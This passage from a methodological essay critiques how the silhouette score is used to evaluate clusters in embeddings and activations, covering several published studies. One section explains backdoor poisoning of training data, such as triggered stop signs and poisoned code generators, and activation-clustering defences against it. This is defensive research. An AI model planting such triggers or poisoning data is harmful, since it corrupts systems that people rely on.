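| 64 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
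| 161 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

In each of the last three rows, the clusters move up one category on the textbook scale although neither the data nor the partition has changed.

A large offset shared by all the points makes every cosine similarity close to 1, but this needn't affect the silhouette score. The score depends on the ratio of a, a point's mean distance to the rest of its own cluster, to b, its mean distance to the nearest other cluster. If the offset is at right angles to the line between the cluster centres, a and b shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The offset does affect the score when the clusters differ along its direction, because they then differ partly in vector length, which cosine distance ignores.

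Length normalisation divides each vector by its length. The squared Euclidean distance between two normalised vectors is twice their cosine distance. If an analyst uses ordinary Euclidean distance instead, the square root returns the ASW in this example to its value in the middle column. Two papers that both describe their vectors as normalised could therefore report 0.18 and 0.33 for the same clusters, depending on which distance they use.

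Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so a few large coordinates no longer dominate. Whether this helps depends on which coordinates separate the clusters. In the earlier example, the centres are 10 apart and one unrelated coordinate holds half of the variance. If the separation is spread thinly over many of the ordinary coordinates, standardising doubles the ASW from 0.003 to 0.006.

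If the separation lies along a single coordinate, the gap between the two clusters gives that coordinate a standard deviation of about 5. Standardising divides by that value, which shrinks the gap from 10 to about 2, and the ASW falls to 0.0002. The means of two equal-sized clusters can never be more than 2 apart along a standardised coordinate, however far apart they were before.

### Keeping only a few directions

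Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the principal axes with the most variance and drops the rest. Dropping axes shortens distances, so a and b both fall. If the clusters differ along an axis that remains, a falls by a larger proportion than b and the ASW rises.

The table compares two real clusters, whose centres are 10 apart and whose variance is 1 in every direction, to a single round cloud cut in half. It assumes there are enough points for PCA to find the line between the two centres.

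| Dimensions kept | ASW, two real clusters | ASW, one cloud cut in half |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.006 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

Reducing the data to 10 dimensions with PCA makes the real clusters stand out clearly. But it also raises the silhouette score of the single cloud, and in one dimension that score is high enough to suggest a reasonable structure. The comparison is fair only if a structureless reference goes through the same reduction as the real data. This matters even more with few prompts, because PCA will pick out directions in which the sample happens to be wide.

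PCA can also merge clusters. It ranks directions by variance, so two groups that differ only along a low-variance direction will merge when that direction is dropped. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is equivalent to PCA if the data are centred. Without centring, its first direction often points roughly towards the mean, so one of the retained dimensions mostly records an offset that all the points share.

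### UMAP and the news articles

UMAP, a popular method for plotting high-dimensional data, changes distances more drastically. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in a few dimensions, with linked points close together and unlinked points apart. The user chooses how many neighbours to link and how tightly the points can pack. After UMAP, a depends partly on the packing setting, and b depends on how far the algorithm pushes unlinked groups apart. A narrow gap in the original data can become wide if few links cross it.

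Zve, Icard and colleagues (2025), in *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models*, used UMAP in this way to study how news topics emerge. They used nine models to embed 102 French articles about a dispute over an energy company's research centre. They then reduced the embeddings to 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions and clustered them with a density-based algorithm, repeating this as articles accumulated month by month. In 10 dimensions, the silhouette score for the body text averaged 0.62 across the nine models. A second collection, of 312 English articles on greenhouse gases, averaged 0.53.

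These scores are based on distances in the UMAP projection. The same groups could be far apart or barely separated in the original embeddings, which have 384 to 1,024 dimensions. An analyst can check by keeping the same cluster assignments and recomputing the ASW in the original space.

A high score after UMAP can mean little. The highest score for the French body text, 0.94, came from DistilBERT, a model for English. On the English articles, the same model had the lowest of the nine scores, 0.50. The French score is not evidence that DistilBERT sorted French news by topic better than the models trained on French. Perhaps its French embeddings split on something superficial, such as article length.

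Zve and colleagues also used the silhouette score to choose their settings, and DistilBERT influenced that choice. With 10 dimensions, body text averaged 0.62 and headlines 0.54. Without DistilBERT, the averages are 0.58 and 0.56. The study's main finding, that about 80 percent of articles outside any cluster later join one, depends on the clusters these settings produced.

### Comparing scores from different spaces

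As Tomašev and Radovanović warned, a higher score in a different space needn't mean a better partition. *Deep Clustering Evaluation* (Wang and Ye, 2024) studied this problem for methods in which a neural network compresses the data before an algorithm clusters them. Each run produces its own compressed space and partition. Researchers commonly score each partition in its own space and prefer the one with the highest score.

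Wang and Ye prove that this can favour the worse partition even if the score ranks partitions perfectly within each space. The proof assumes that switching spaces can change the score by more than switching partitions can. The result depends mostly on that assumption, but the examples with PCA and cosine distance show that real analyses could easily meet it.

Their alternative, called ACE, scores every partition in every space:

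1. Discard the spaces in which a statistical test finds no sign of more than one peak in the data.
2. Score all the partitions in each remaining space, and group the spaces that rank the partitions similarly.
3. Within each group, average the scores, giving more weight to spaces whose rankings agree with many others. Use the averages from the group that scores highest overall.

ACE was tested on simulated data with 1,000 points in 20 clusters and 50,000 coordinates, only 50 of which separated the clusters. K-means was run in each of 40 smaller spaces, which were made by selecting 100 coordinates at a time and, in most cases, applying UMAP. ACE's ranking of the partitions generally came closest to the ranking by true labels. When the clusters were noisier, scoring each partition in its own space did much worse, and so did scoring them all in the original space. Scoring in the original space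 worked considerably better when 10,000 further coordinates carried a weak signal, as the two-cluster formula would predict.

Agreement between spaces doesn't prove that they are right, because spaces with the same flaw will also agree. Wang and Ye recognise this, so they select the group with the highest scores. But a space that stretches the data into an unbroken curve can also score high, so ACE could still choose badly if many candidate spaces do this.

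### Comparing layers

Each layer of a language model also has its own activation space. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared silhouette scores across layers to find where a model represents meaning independently of language. They gave models the same questions in several languages and computed two scores at each layer, one with the activation vectors grouped by language and one with them grouped by question. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the language score was high in the early and late layers and low in the middle, while the question score showed the opposite pattern. They selected the layer where the question score exceeded the language score by the most. In seven models, that layer was 44 to 68 percent of the way through the network.

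This use of the score is better than most because the labels existed before the analysis, so no clustering algorithm could inflate the result. Both scores within a layer also use the same points and distances, but the comparison between layers is less reliable.

Suppose each activation vector is the sum of a part for the question, a part for the language and some other variation, all independent and high-dimensional. The silhouette score for grouping by question or by language is then approximately 1 − √(1 − share), where the share is the fraction of the total variance due to that part. If the question accounts for 60 percent and the language for 20 percent, the scores are 0.37 and 0.11, a difference of 0.26. If another layer has enough extra variation to halve both shares, the scores are 0.16 and 0.05, a difference of 0.11. The method would select the first layer, even though the question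 explains three times as much variance as the language in both layers.

Yang and colleagues have separate evidence for the middle layers. They trained a small classifier to recognise harmful questions from the activation vectors at the selected layer, then trained the model to use the classifier's output when answering. Across ten languages, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 24.7 to 2.8 percent. With the classifier at the final layer, it was 8.0 percent. They tried only four other layers, two near the input and two near the output, so the experiment supports choosing a middle layer but doesn't show that the silhouette score found the best one.

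A low language score is also weaker evidence of mixing than it seems, because b uses only the nearest other cluster. If ten languages formed five pairs that were far apart from each other, with the two languages in each pair completely mixed, a would be about equal to b for every point and the language score would be about 0. But you could still tell from a vector which pair its language belonged to.

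Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) raised this objection for biology in *Shortcomings of Silhouette in Single-Cell Integration Benchmarking*. Biologists who combine cell measurements from several laboratories want to remove the differences between laboratories, and many take a silhouette score near 0 for the laboratory labels as a sign of success. But the score can be near 0 even when each laboratory's cells mix with those of only one other laboratory and stay separate from the rest.

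## Two published uses on activations: poisoned training data and mathematical reasoning

One of the first uses of the silhouette score on activations was to detect poisoned training data. Someone who can add examples to a network's training data can plant a backdoor that makes the trained network give a wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appears in the input. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) looked for the planted examples after training, without relying on data known to be clean. In one test, the poisoned examples were pictures of stop signs with a yellow note stuck on them, labelled as speed limit signs.

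A network that has learned the backdoor puts a real speed limit sign and a marked stop sign in the same class, but for different reasons. Chen and colleagues expected the difference to show in the activations, and searched for it in five steps:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data, then run every training example through it and keep the activation vector from the last hidden layer.
2. Sort the vectors by the class the network assigns.
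3. Reduce each vector to 10 numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of each other.
4. Split each class in two with k-means.
5. Decide whether either half is poison.

They reduced the dimensionality of the vectors to limit distance concentration. The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters "regardless of whether poison is present or not".

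The silhouette score was one of three ways they tried to make that decision. A high score would mean that the class really consists of two groups, and the smaller group would be the suspect. They suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, based on these scores:

| Class | Share of poison | ASW with poison | ASW when clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 15% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
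| Digit 2 | 15% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 15% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 15% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 as one class | 15% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Speed limit signs | 15% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 10% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

A threshold of 0.12 classifies 18 of these 20 cases correctly, missing the poison in digit 2 and in the warning signs. But Chen and colleagues chose the range after seeing the scores, so the table can't show how well the threshold would work on new data.

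The warning signs are the most instructive row because the ASW was 0.09 both with and without poison in the class. K-means separated the poisoned examples from the real warning signs with 100 percent accuracy. When the class had no poison, k-means still split it into two parts, of 45 and 55 percent.

The method's main results are much better than this. With 10 percent poison, it correctly classified 99.97 percent of the digit images as poisoned or clean, and it made no mistakes on the road signs or film reviews. (Clustering the raw pixels of the digits in the same way gave 58.6 percent.) Those results didn't depend on the silhouette, because Chen and colleagues used a different test for step five. They removed a cluster, trained a new network without it, and used the new network to classify the removed examples. It gave most legitimate examples their own label and most poisoned ones the label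 of the class they had come from. The ratio of the first outcome to the second was at least 3.5 for every clean class and at most 0.13 for every poisoned one. Chen and colleagues recommend this test over the silhouette score. It takes longer, but it measures what a network learns from the examples, which distances between activation vectors can't show.

### Where the threshold comes from

The suggested threshold depends heavily on the choice of 10 components. ICA normally rescales all its components to the same variance, so a class with no structure becomes a roughly round cloud in 10 dimensions. Splitting that cloud in half gives an ASW of about 0.06, and the clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11.

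The rescaling also limits how far apart the poison and the clean examples can be. If a share q of the class is poison and each component has variance 1, the centres of the two groups are at most 1/√(q(1 − q)) apart, which is 2.8 for 15 percent poison. At the maximum separation, the other directions still contribute a variance of 9. If both groups are equally spread out, the two-cluster formula then gives an ASW of 0.21 for 10 percent poison, 0.17 for 15 percent and 0.11 for 30 percent.

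The measured scores follow the same order. The eight classes with 15 percent poison averaged 0.19, the film reviews scored 0.30 and the warning signs 0.09. Individual classes deviate a lot, perhaps because the poison and the clean examples aren't equally spread out. But the calculation explains why the warning signs scored so low even though they were perfectly separated, because they contained the most poison.

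The table shows how both values would change with the number of components.

| Components | ASW, structureless class | ASW, 15% poison at the largest possible separation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 14 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Chen and colleagues tried 6, 10 and 14 components and separated the poisoned data about equally well each time. A threshold of 0.12 would be reasonable for 10 components, but with 14, a typical poisoned class could score at most about 0.12.

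### Other networks, other thresholds

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, found that Chen and colleagues' threshold doesn't carry over to other data and networks. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection, and split each class in two. The highest score for a clean class was 0.52 with a wide version of the ResNet architecture, 0.29 with a narrow version, 0.23 with MobileNetV2 and 0.24 with DenseNet. The threshold would have raised a false alarm on every architecture.

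Part of the increase may come from preprocessing. Xiang and colleagues describe the reduction to 10 dimensions as PCA, which doesn't equalise the variances, and one dominant direction can give even a single cloud of points a high score. Preprocessing can't explain the whole increase, though, because the four architectures also differ from each other. Scores also vary between training runs, and the highest scores for six wide ResNets trained on clean data ranged from 0.35 to 0.51.

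When Xiang and colleagues raised the silhouette threshold enough to avoid false alarms on the wide ResNet, they missed more than half of 18 poisoned training sets. Yet in 14 of the 18 sets, the smaller k-means cluster in the poisoned class contained at least 87 percent of the poisoned images and less than 1 percent of the clean ones. Nearly correct partitions often scored no higher than a clean class could.

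With the narrow ResNet, k-means itself often failed to separate poisoned images from clean ones. Xiang and colleagues explain that if a class contains several natural kinds of image and the poison isn't far from them, k-means splits the class by kind instead of separating out the poison. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied triggers that work on networks nobody has poisoned. It found that the silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets that included triggered images. Many of the clean sets scored near the top of the range.

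Skipping the silhouette check altogether is worse. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) applied activation clustering to three code-generating models without using the silhouette. For one of the models, one combination of settings flagged 61 percent of the examples in unpoisoned training data, while another flagged only 1 percent.

### What a trusted clean sample adds

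Chen and colleagues noted that a trusted clean data set, if available, can provide the score to expect without poison. This is much better than a fixed threshold, because a score of 0.3 is unremarkable for a wide ResNet but very high for a digit classifier. But training runs differ, so the clean sample has to go through the same network as the suspect data, and a single clean score isn't enough to set a reliable limit.

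Setting a threshold on clean data also can't fix a measure that responds to the wrong thing. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, used trusted images to set thresholds for five detection methods, aiming for a false alarm rate of 5 percent. For activation clustering, they applied the threshold to the relative size of the two clusters, another of Chen and colleagues' three options. With the resulting threshold, the method often accepted both clusters as clean, even in cases where the poisoned data was perfectly separable. The thresholds worked as intended for three methods that use the clean images more directly.

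One of the three methods, their own, measures the distance and direction from the centre of the trusted images in a class to the centre of a suspect cluster in the same class. It then adds that difference to the activations of trusted images from other classes. If the network now assigns many of them to the suspect class, the cluster is probably poisoned. On handwritten digits, the method found 97 to 98 percent of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the clean ones. Guo and colleagues point out that clean classes often form several clusters of their own, so even proof that a class has two clusters wouldn't show that one of them is poisoned.

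### Clustering mathematical solutions

In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) used the silhouette score to support their claim that a language model's activations group mathematics problems by the model's approach, such as checking every case or eliminating variables, rather than by topic, such as algebra or geometry.

They gave 3,800 problems from five sources to eight open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote a solution, then processed the same text again while they recorded three numbers for each module. Two measure the average size of the module's activations over the whole solution. The third is activation size multiplied by the size of the gradient, where the gradient measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on the module's weights. Each point is therefore a summary of a whole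 solution, which they call a signature, rather than an activation vector for a single token.

They clustered the signatures separately for each of the 40 combinations of model and source. They scaled every signature to length 1, reduced it to 20 dimensions with SVD and scaled it again. They then ran k-means for every k from 5 to 12 and kept the k with the highest ASW. The scores ranged from 0.123 to 0.323, with a mean of 0.204.

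| Source | Problems | Mean k | Mean ASW | Range of ASW | Clusters mostly on one topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Mathematics (generated from templates) | 1,000 | 6.75 | 0.283 | 0.241–0.323 | 52% |
| MathQA (word problems) | 400 | 5.25 | 0.200 | 0.158–0.249 | 26% |
| NuminaMath (competition problems) | 1,000 | 5.75 | 0.195 | 0.160–0.228 | 2% |
| Hendrycks MATH (competition problems) | 1,200 | 5.00 | 0.175 | 0.149–0.252 | 0% |
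| GSM8K (school word problems) | 200 | 5.38 | 0.166 | 0.123–0.202 | 100% (it has only one topic) |

### Why beating random partitions isn't enough

To test whether the clusters were real, Goudarzi and colleagues compared each k-means partition with 200 random ones that had the same cluster sizes. The k-means partition had the highest score in all 40 cases, so the p-value was 1/201 each time, the lowest possible with 200 comparisons. They concluded that "the clusters are real".

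The test rules out one explanation, that the scores come only from the number and sizes of the clusters. But k-means would also pass it on data with no clusters. For example, if k-means splits 1,000 points from a single round Gaussian cloud in 20 dimensions into two halves, the ASW is about 0.03. In a random partition, both halves are random samples of the same cloud, so a and b are nearly equal for every point and the ASW stays within a few thousandths of zero. The k-means score would be higher than the scores of all 200 random partitions, so the p-value would again be 1/201.

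Scoring random partitions shows how well an arbitrary grouping of these points does. Testing whether the points form clusters requires comparing their k-means score with the score k-means gets on data that has no clusters. The poisoning study had something close to this baseline. It computed its clean scores from separate networks trained without poison, and it applied the same dimensionality reduction and k-means to their activations as to the poisoned classes.

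The scores themselves are within reach of a continuum. Suppose the signatures form an unbroken ring of radius R, and k-means cuts it into five equal arcs. The mean squared distance from a point to its own arc is 0.25R², and to the nearest other arc 0.92R². If the remaining variance, T, is spread thinly over many other directions, then

ASW ≈ 1 − √((2T + 0.25R²) / (2T + 0.92R²)).

This gives 0.12 if the ring accounts for half of the total variance, 0.19 if two thirds, and 0.32 if six sevenths. These scores cover the whole range that Goudarzi and colleagues measured. Real clusters with a lot of unrelated variance could produce the same scores. The templated problems in DeepMind Mathematics are the most likely to form separate groups, and they scored highest.

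Their comparison with ordinary text shows how little the random-partition test can distinguish. They also clustered the solutions by their words, using the same steps, and those partitions passed the test in all 40 cases too. Yet the two divisions were very different, with 82 percent of the word-based clusters mostly on one topic, against 37 percent of the activation-based ones, so the signatures aren't just a copy of the vocabulary. Both divisions may reflect something real about the solutions, but passing the test doesn't show whether either follows a gap in the data.

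The choice of k is also doubtful. On Hendrycks MATH, the search selected k = 5, the lowest value allowed, for all eight models. The cluster totals for the other sources imply that at least 21 of the 40 searches selected 5. A smaller k might have scored higher, but the searches didn't test one. Goudarzi and colleagues caution that their clusters aren't a unique or complete classification of approaches, which is safer than concluding that the models have five approaches.

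### The judges' labels

The other evidence is stronger, but it supports a different claim. Goudarzi and colleagues took the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster and asked two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, whether they shared an approach. A cluster counted as coherent only if at least four of the five followed the approach the judge had named. The approach also had to be specific and either narrower than a topic or common to several topics. The judges also saw control sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters of the same model and source.

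| Judge | Coherent clusters (of 225) | Coherent controls (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 11% |

This is good evidence that solutions with similar signatures tend to use similar approaches. In one cluster, the five central problems came from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, so grouping by topic would have separated them, but the model had solved each by turning the conditions into equations and eliminating variables. AI judges have known biases, as Goudarzi and colleagues acknowledge, but a general tendency to find patterns would have raised the rate for the controls as well.

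Activations that formed a continuum would also pass this test. If you cut a rainbow into five bands at arbitrary places, the five shades nearest the middle of one band will look more alike than five shades picked at random from the other bands. The real sets contained solutions close to a single point, while the control sets were scattered, so the judges may have detected closeness rather than membership of a cluster. A fairer control would be a randomly chosen solution and its four nearest neighbours. The clusters on Hendrycks MATH also have 240 members on average, so the judges saw only about 2 percent of an average cluster, and none of the solutions near its boundaries.

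### Changing the approach

The last experiment varied the prompts. Goudarzi and colleagues took 50 problems and wrote 100 paraphrases and 130 prompts that each asked for a particular valid approach. They had each model solve the originals and all the variants, then clustered its signatures again. In seven of the eight models, 70 to 84 percent of the paraphrases stayed in the same cluster as the original problem. Across all eight models, 60 to 96 percent of problems had approach prompts that fell into at least two clusters.

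These two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first counts individual paraphrases and the second counts problems. A problem counts as shifted if any of its approach prompts lands in a different cluster from the others. With two or three prompts per problem, a shift will happen fairly often even if each prompt is quite stable. The last column of the table estimates what the shift rate would be if approach prompts moved solutions no more than paraphrases did. It assumes five clusters, independent moves, and two approach prompts for 40 percent of problems and three for the rest, which matches the average of 2.6.

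| Model | Paraphrases that stayed | Shift rate reported | Shift rate expected from paraphrase-sized moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 64% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 64% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| Ministral-8B | 82% | 94% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 96% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 70% | 84% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 72% | 78% | 56% |

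The reported rate is higher than the expected rate in every row, so the finding that asking for another approach moved solutions between clusters more than rewording did still holds. The effect is large for Ministral-8B and small for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the difference of 8 points is about the size of the sampling error with 50 problems. The expected rates are probably a little too high, because some problems are likely less stable than others, and their variants would then tend to move together.

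The result shows that the signature depends on how the model solves a problem, because the approach changed while the problem stayed the same. This is better evidence of meaning than any silhouette score, but it doesn't require gaps between the clusters. On a closed curve cut into equal pieces, a step crosses a cut 25 percent of the time if it is a quarter as long as a piece, and 75 percent of the time if it is three quarters as long. If paraphrases cause small steps and new approaches cause large ones, a continuum will produce the same pattern.

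The paraphrase results might be weak evidence against wide gaps between clusters. In the seven models that passed, 16 to 30 percent of the paraphrases changed cluster, which is a lot for a change of wording if the clusters are well separated. But rewording a question can also lead a model to solve the problem in a different way, and then the solution should change cluster.

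## When the clusters are types of behaviour

Goudarzi and colleagues clustered activations and then checked whether the clusters matched how the models solved problems. Other researchers cluster behaviour more directly, grouping a network's components by what they do, whole models by how they grade, or agents' runs by how they fail. Unlike activations, behaviours are not already vectors, so researchers have to decide what to measure before they can compute any distances.

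Some researchers choose a few measurements by hand. Others describe each model by its scores on a set of tasks, or use embeddings of transcripts.

### The features decide what can cluster

Suppose the features of an agent's run are its length in steps and the share of its actions that repeat earlier ones. In squared distance, a difference of 50 steps counts 10,000 times as much as a difference of 0.5 in the share, so k-means would group the runs by length. Standardising both features gives them equal weight, but that is also the analyst's choice, and including three measures of the same trait still counts that trait three times.

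*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) shows how much this matters. To find the kinds of task that language models fail, Saban took 1,253 hard tasks from six benchmarks and represented each as a vector that combined an embedding of its text with a record of which of 18 models had passed it. Saban varied the weight on the text, reduced the vectors to 30 dimensions with UMAP and clustered them with HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm.

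| Weight on text | Clusters | Clusters that mix benchmarks | Tasks left unclustered | ASW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 81% | 20% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 87% | 3% | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 79% | 24% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 67% | 26% | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 25% | 16% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 15 | 40% | 45% | 0.09 |

When the text has little weight, most clusters span more than one benchmark, but at a weight of 0.7, three quarters of them fall within a single benchmark. The tasks and models are the same in every row, so the number and kind of clusters depend heavily on the weight, which the analyst picks. According to Saban, the silhouette score determined the weight, but the chosen value, 0.1, has a lower score than three of the others. The scores couldn't have shown which weight was best anyway, because the distances differ from row to row.

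### Attention heads in protein models

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studies two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, which predict hidden amino acids in a protein sequence. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations, and the models can use one copy to fill in the other. They do this with attention heads, components that move information between positions in the sequence. The paper identifies 149 heads that are important for this task in ESM-3 and 102 in ESM-C.

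They first looked at the heads' attention patterns and saw three types. Some heads attend to positions a fixed distance away in the sequence, some attend to particular amino acids, and some, called induction heads, attend to the matching position in the other copy. They then defined nine features, standardised them and ran k-means for every k from 2 to 10.

| Model | k with the highest ASW | k chosen | Fixed-distance heads | Amino-acid heads | Induction heads |
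|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-3 | 3 | 3 | 99 | 43 | 7 |
| ESM-C | 2 | 3 | 62 | 28 | 12 |

For ESM-C, the paper uses three clusters because two would have merged the fixed-distance and amino-acid heads, and because a second criterion, the "elbow" where extra clusters stop making the groups much tighter, also gave three. The paper reports this openly, and the decision was probably sensible, because if the induction heads are far from both other groups, merging those two groups can raise the silhouette score even when they are distinct. But it means that the choice of k for ESM-C was based on the paper's interpretation of the heads rather than on the silhouette score.

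The clusters are also hard to count as an independent discovery, because Pomerants and colleagues designed several of the features to capture patterns they had already seen. They included one feature partly because it helps to distinguish amino-acid heads from fixed-distance heads. In ESM-3, the induction heads have the highest averages on three related features, which measure induction, focus on repeats and sensitivity to changes in the other copy. Standardising the features also lets a small group stand out. On a single feature, seven heads out of 149 can lie up to 4.7 standard deviations from the rest, while two equal halves can be at most 2 apart.

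They checked the clusters with an analysis of variance and found that the cluster averages differed on every feature (p < 0.01). This doesn't add much evidence, because k-means had used the same features to form the clusters. Even if you cut a single bell-shaped spread of 149 heads in the middle, the averages of the two halves are about 16 standard errors apart.

Tracing what each group contributes to the prediction gives better evidence. In both models, the induction heads are the first group to promote the correct amino acid, and they do so in the middle layers. This supports a functional difference between the groups, whether or not a gap separates them.

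### Six grading styles from 18 models

In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 language models from four companies grade 6,081 student answers to programming questions as 0, 0.5 or 1. Jukiewicz described each model by how often it gave each grade, then clustered the models with k-means for every k from 2 to 17. The ASW peaked at about 0.5 for k = 6, which Jukiewicz took as evidence of six well-separated groups.

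The descriptions of the six styles come from a second analysis, which grouped models by the rank correlation between their grades. Five of the groups are model families, and the sixth contains two outliers. Jukiewicz says that the k-means clusters are consistent with these groups, but the published counts don't support this:

| Model | Named group | Grade 0 | Grade 0.5 | Grade 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
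| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude | 2,838 | 1,399 | 1,844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini | 2,783 | 1,452 | 1,846 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2,893 | 1,345 | 1,843 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | DeepSeek | 3,579 | 798 | 1,704 |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek | 1,956 | 2,729 | 1,396 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Outliers | 4,186 | 264 | 1,631 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Outliers | 1,281 | 2,207 | 2,593 |

The first three models have almost identical counts but belong to three different groups. The two outliers share a group, although only one other pair of models is further apart. The descriptions don't match the counts either. Jukiewicz says the GPT-5 family gives "very few 0 scores", but GPT-5 gave 48 percent of the answers a 0.

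On these counts, the six named groups have an ASW of −0.32, and 17 of the 18 models have negative silhouette widths. The reported 0.5 must therefore belong to some other partition. A partition that ignores company, and puts seven models from three companies in one cluster, has an ASW of 0.45. The correlations show that models from the same family tend to agree about which answers are better. But two models can rank the answers in the same order while one grades much more strictly, so models that agree on ranking don't necessarily share a grading style.

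Even the score of 0.5 is weak evidence of separate styles. About 85 percent of the variance in the counts lies along one direction, from models that often give a 0 to models that often give half marks instead. Eighteen points evenly spaced on a line and cut into six groups of three would have an ASW of 0.43. If the spacing were uneven, k-means could split the points at chance gaps and would usually score higher.

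Six clusters also average only three models each. The 6,081 answers locate each model precisely, but they don't add any models, and models from the same company aren't independent examples. The data are enough to describe how these 18 models grade, but not to determine how many grading styles language models have. A few new releases could easily change the best k.

### A taxonomy of reasoning steps

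In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used far more data points. They studied nine "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. For each model, they averaged the activation vectors within each sentence of its reasoning, using 430,122 sentences from 12,102 prompts.

They trained a sparse autoencoder instead of using a partition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. Such lists often have thousands of entries, but theirs had 5 to 50, and each sentence could use at most three. Each direction became a candidate category of reasoning, such as applying a known formula. A language model read example sentences and wrote a title and description for each category.

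To compare lists of different lengths from different layers, they averaged three scores, all from another language model:

- consistency: how accurately the judge could tell, from the description, whether a sentence belonged to a category;
- completeness: how well the judge thought sentences fitted the categories assigned to them;
- independence: the share of category pairs whose descriptions the judge considered clearly different.

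These scores test whether someone can describe and recognise the categories, which a distance score can't do, but they don't test for gaps between the categories. "Cold", "warm" and "hot" would do well on all three scores, although temperature is continuous. Venhoff and colleagues also tried a geometric measure, the cosine similarity between the category directions, but it was close to 1 for every list, so it couldn't distinguish good lists from bad ones.

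As a check on the results, a person who hadn't seen the model's labels wrote their own for 15 categories. Eight matched, six matched partly and one disagreed. Agreement between people and the three judges was only moderate overall (0.45 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect). When one autoencoder was retrained with five random seeds, 93 percent of the directions in one run had a counterpart in another with a cosine above 0.7. This is weaker evidence of stability if directions within a single run are already similar to each other. It would help to know how often randomly paired categories also exceed 0.7.

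The strongest test was an intervention. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes an ordinary base model towards that kind of reasoning, and they used the thinking model to decide which vector to apply and when. For the four models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76 percent of the accuracy gap between base and thinking model. The choice of category matters, because recovery fell from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent when they picked the category at random in two of these models.

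Recovery was only 11 percent for the four models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, even though their taxonomies had received similar quality scores. A set of categories can therefore be easy to recognise but of little use for steering the base model.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the silhouette on similar behaviours. GPT-5 labelled reasoning steps as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other, and Zhang and colleagues measured the separation between the autoencoder directions most active for each label. Like the languages in Yang and colleagues' study, these labels didn't come from the distances. Reflection and backtracking were much harder to tell apart from each other than from other steps. But Zhang and colleagues rescaled the scores across layers, so the results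 show which layers separate the labels best, not whether any separates them well.

### High scores for agent failures

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) clustered the failed runs of coding agents. It summarised each run by its sequence of actions, such as searching, editing and submitting, and used k-means to split the failures in each data set into two clusters.

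| Data set | Failed runs | ASW | First cluster | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 1,666 | 0.885 | 44%, stuck in a loop, 99 steps on average | 56%, finished cleanly but failed, 29 steps on average |
| SWE-smith | 123 | 0.759 | 99.2%, normal | 0.8%, outlier |

Both scores count as strong on the textbook scale. But in the second result, the cluster with 0.8 percent of the 123 runs contains only one run. This is Rousseeuw's outlier problem, so the score is not evidence about kinds of failure.

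The first result is more convincing. An evenly filled line cut in half would score only 0.63, so the SWE-agent failures probably fall into two groups. It is less clear what separates them, because one group's runs are more than three times as long as the other's. Cho and colleagues found that length adds nothing to their other features when predicting whether a run will fail, but this doesn't show whether length separates the two groups of failures. The researchers could check by comparing looping and non-looping runs of the same length.

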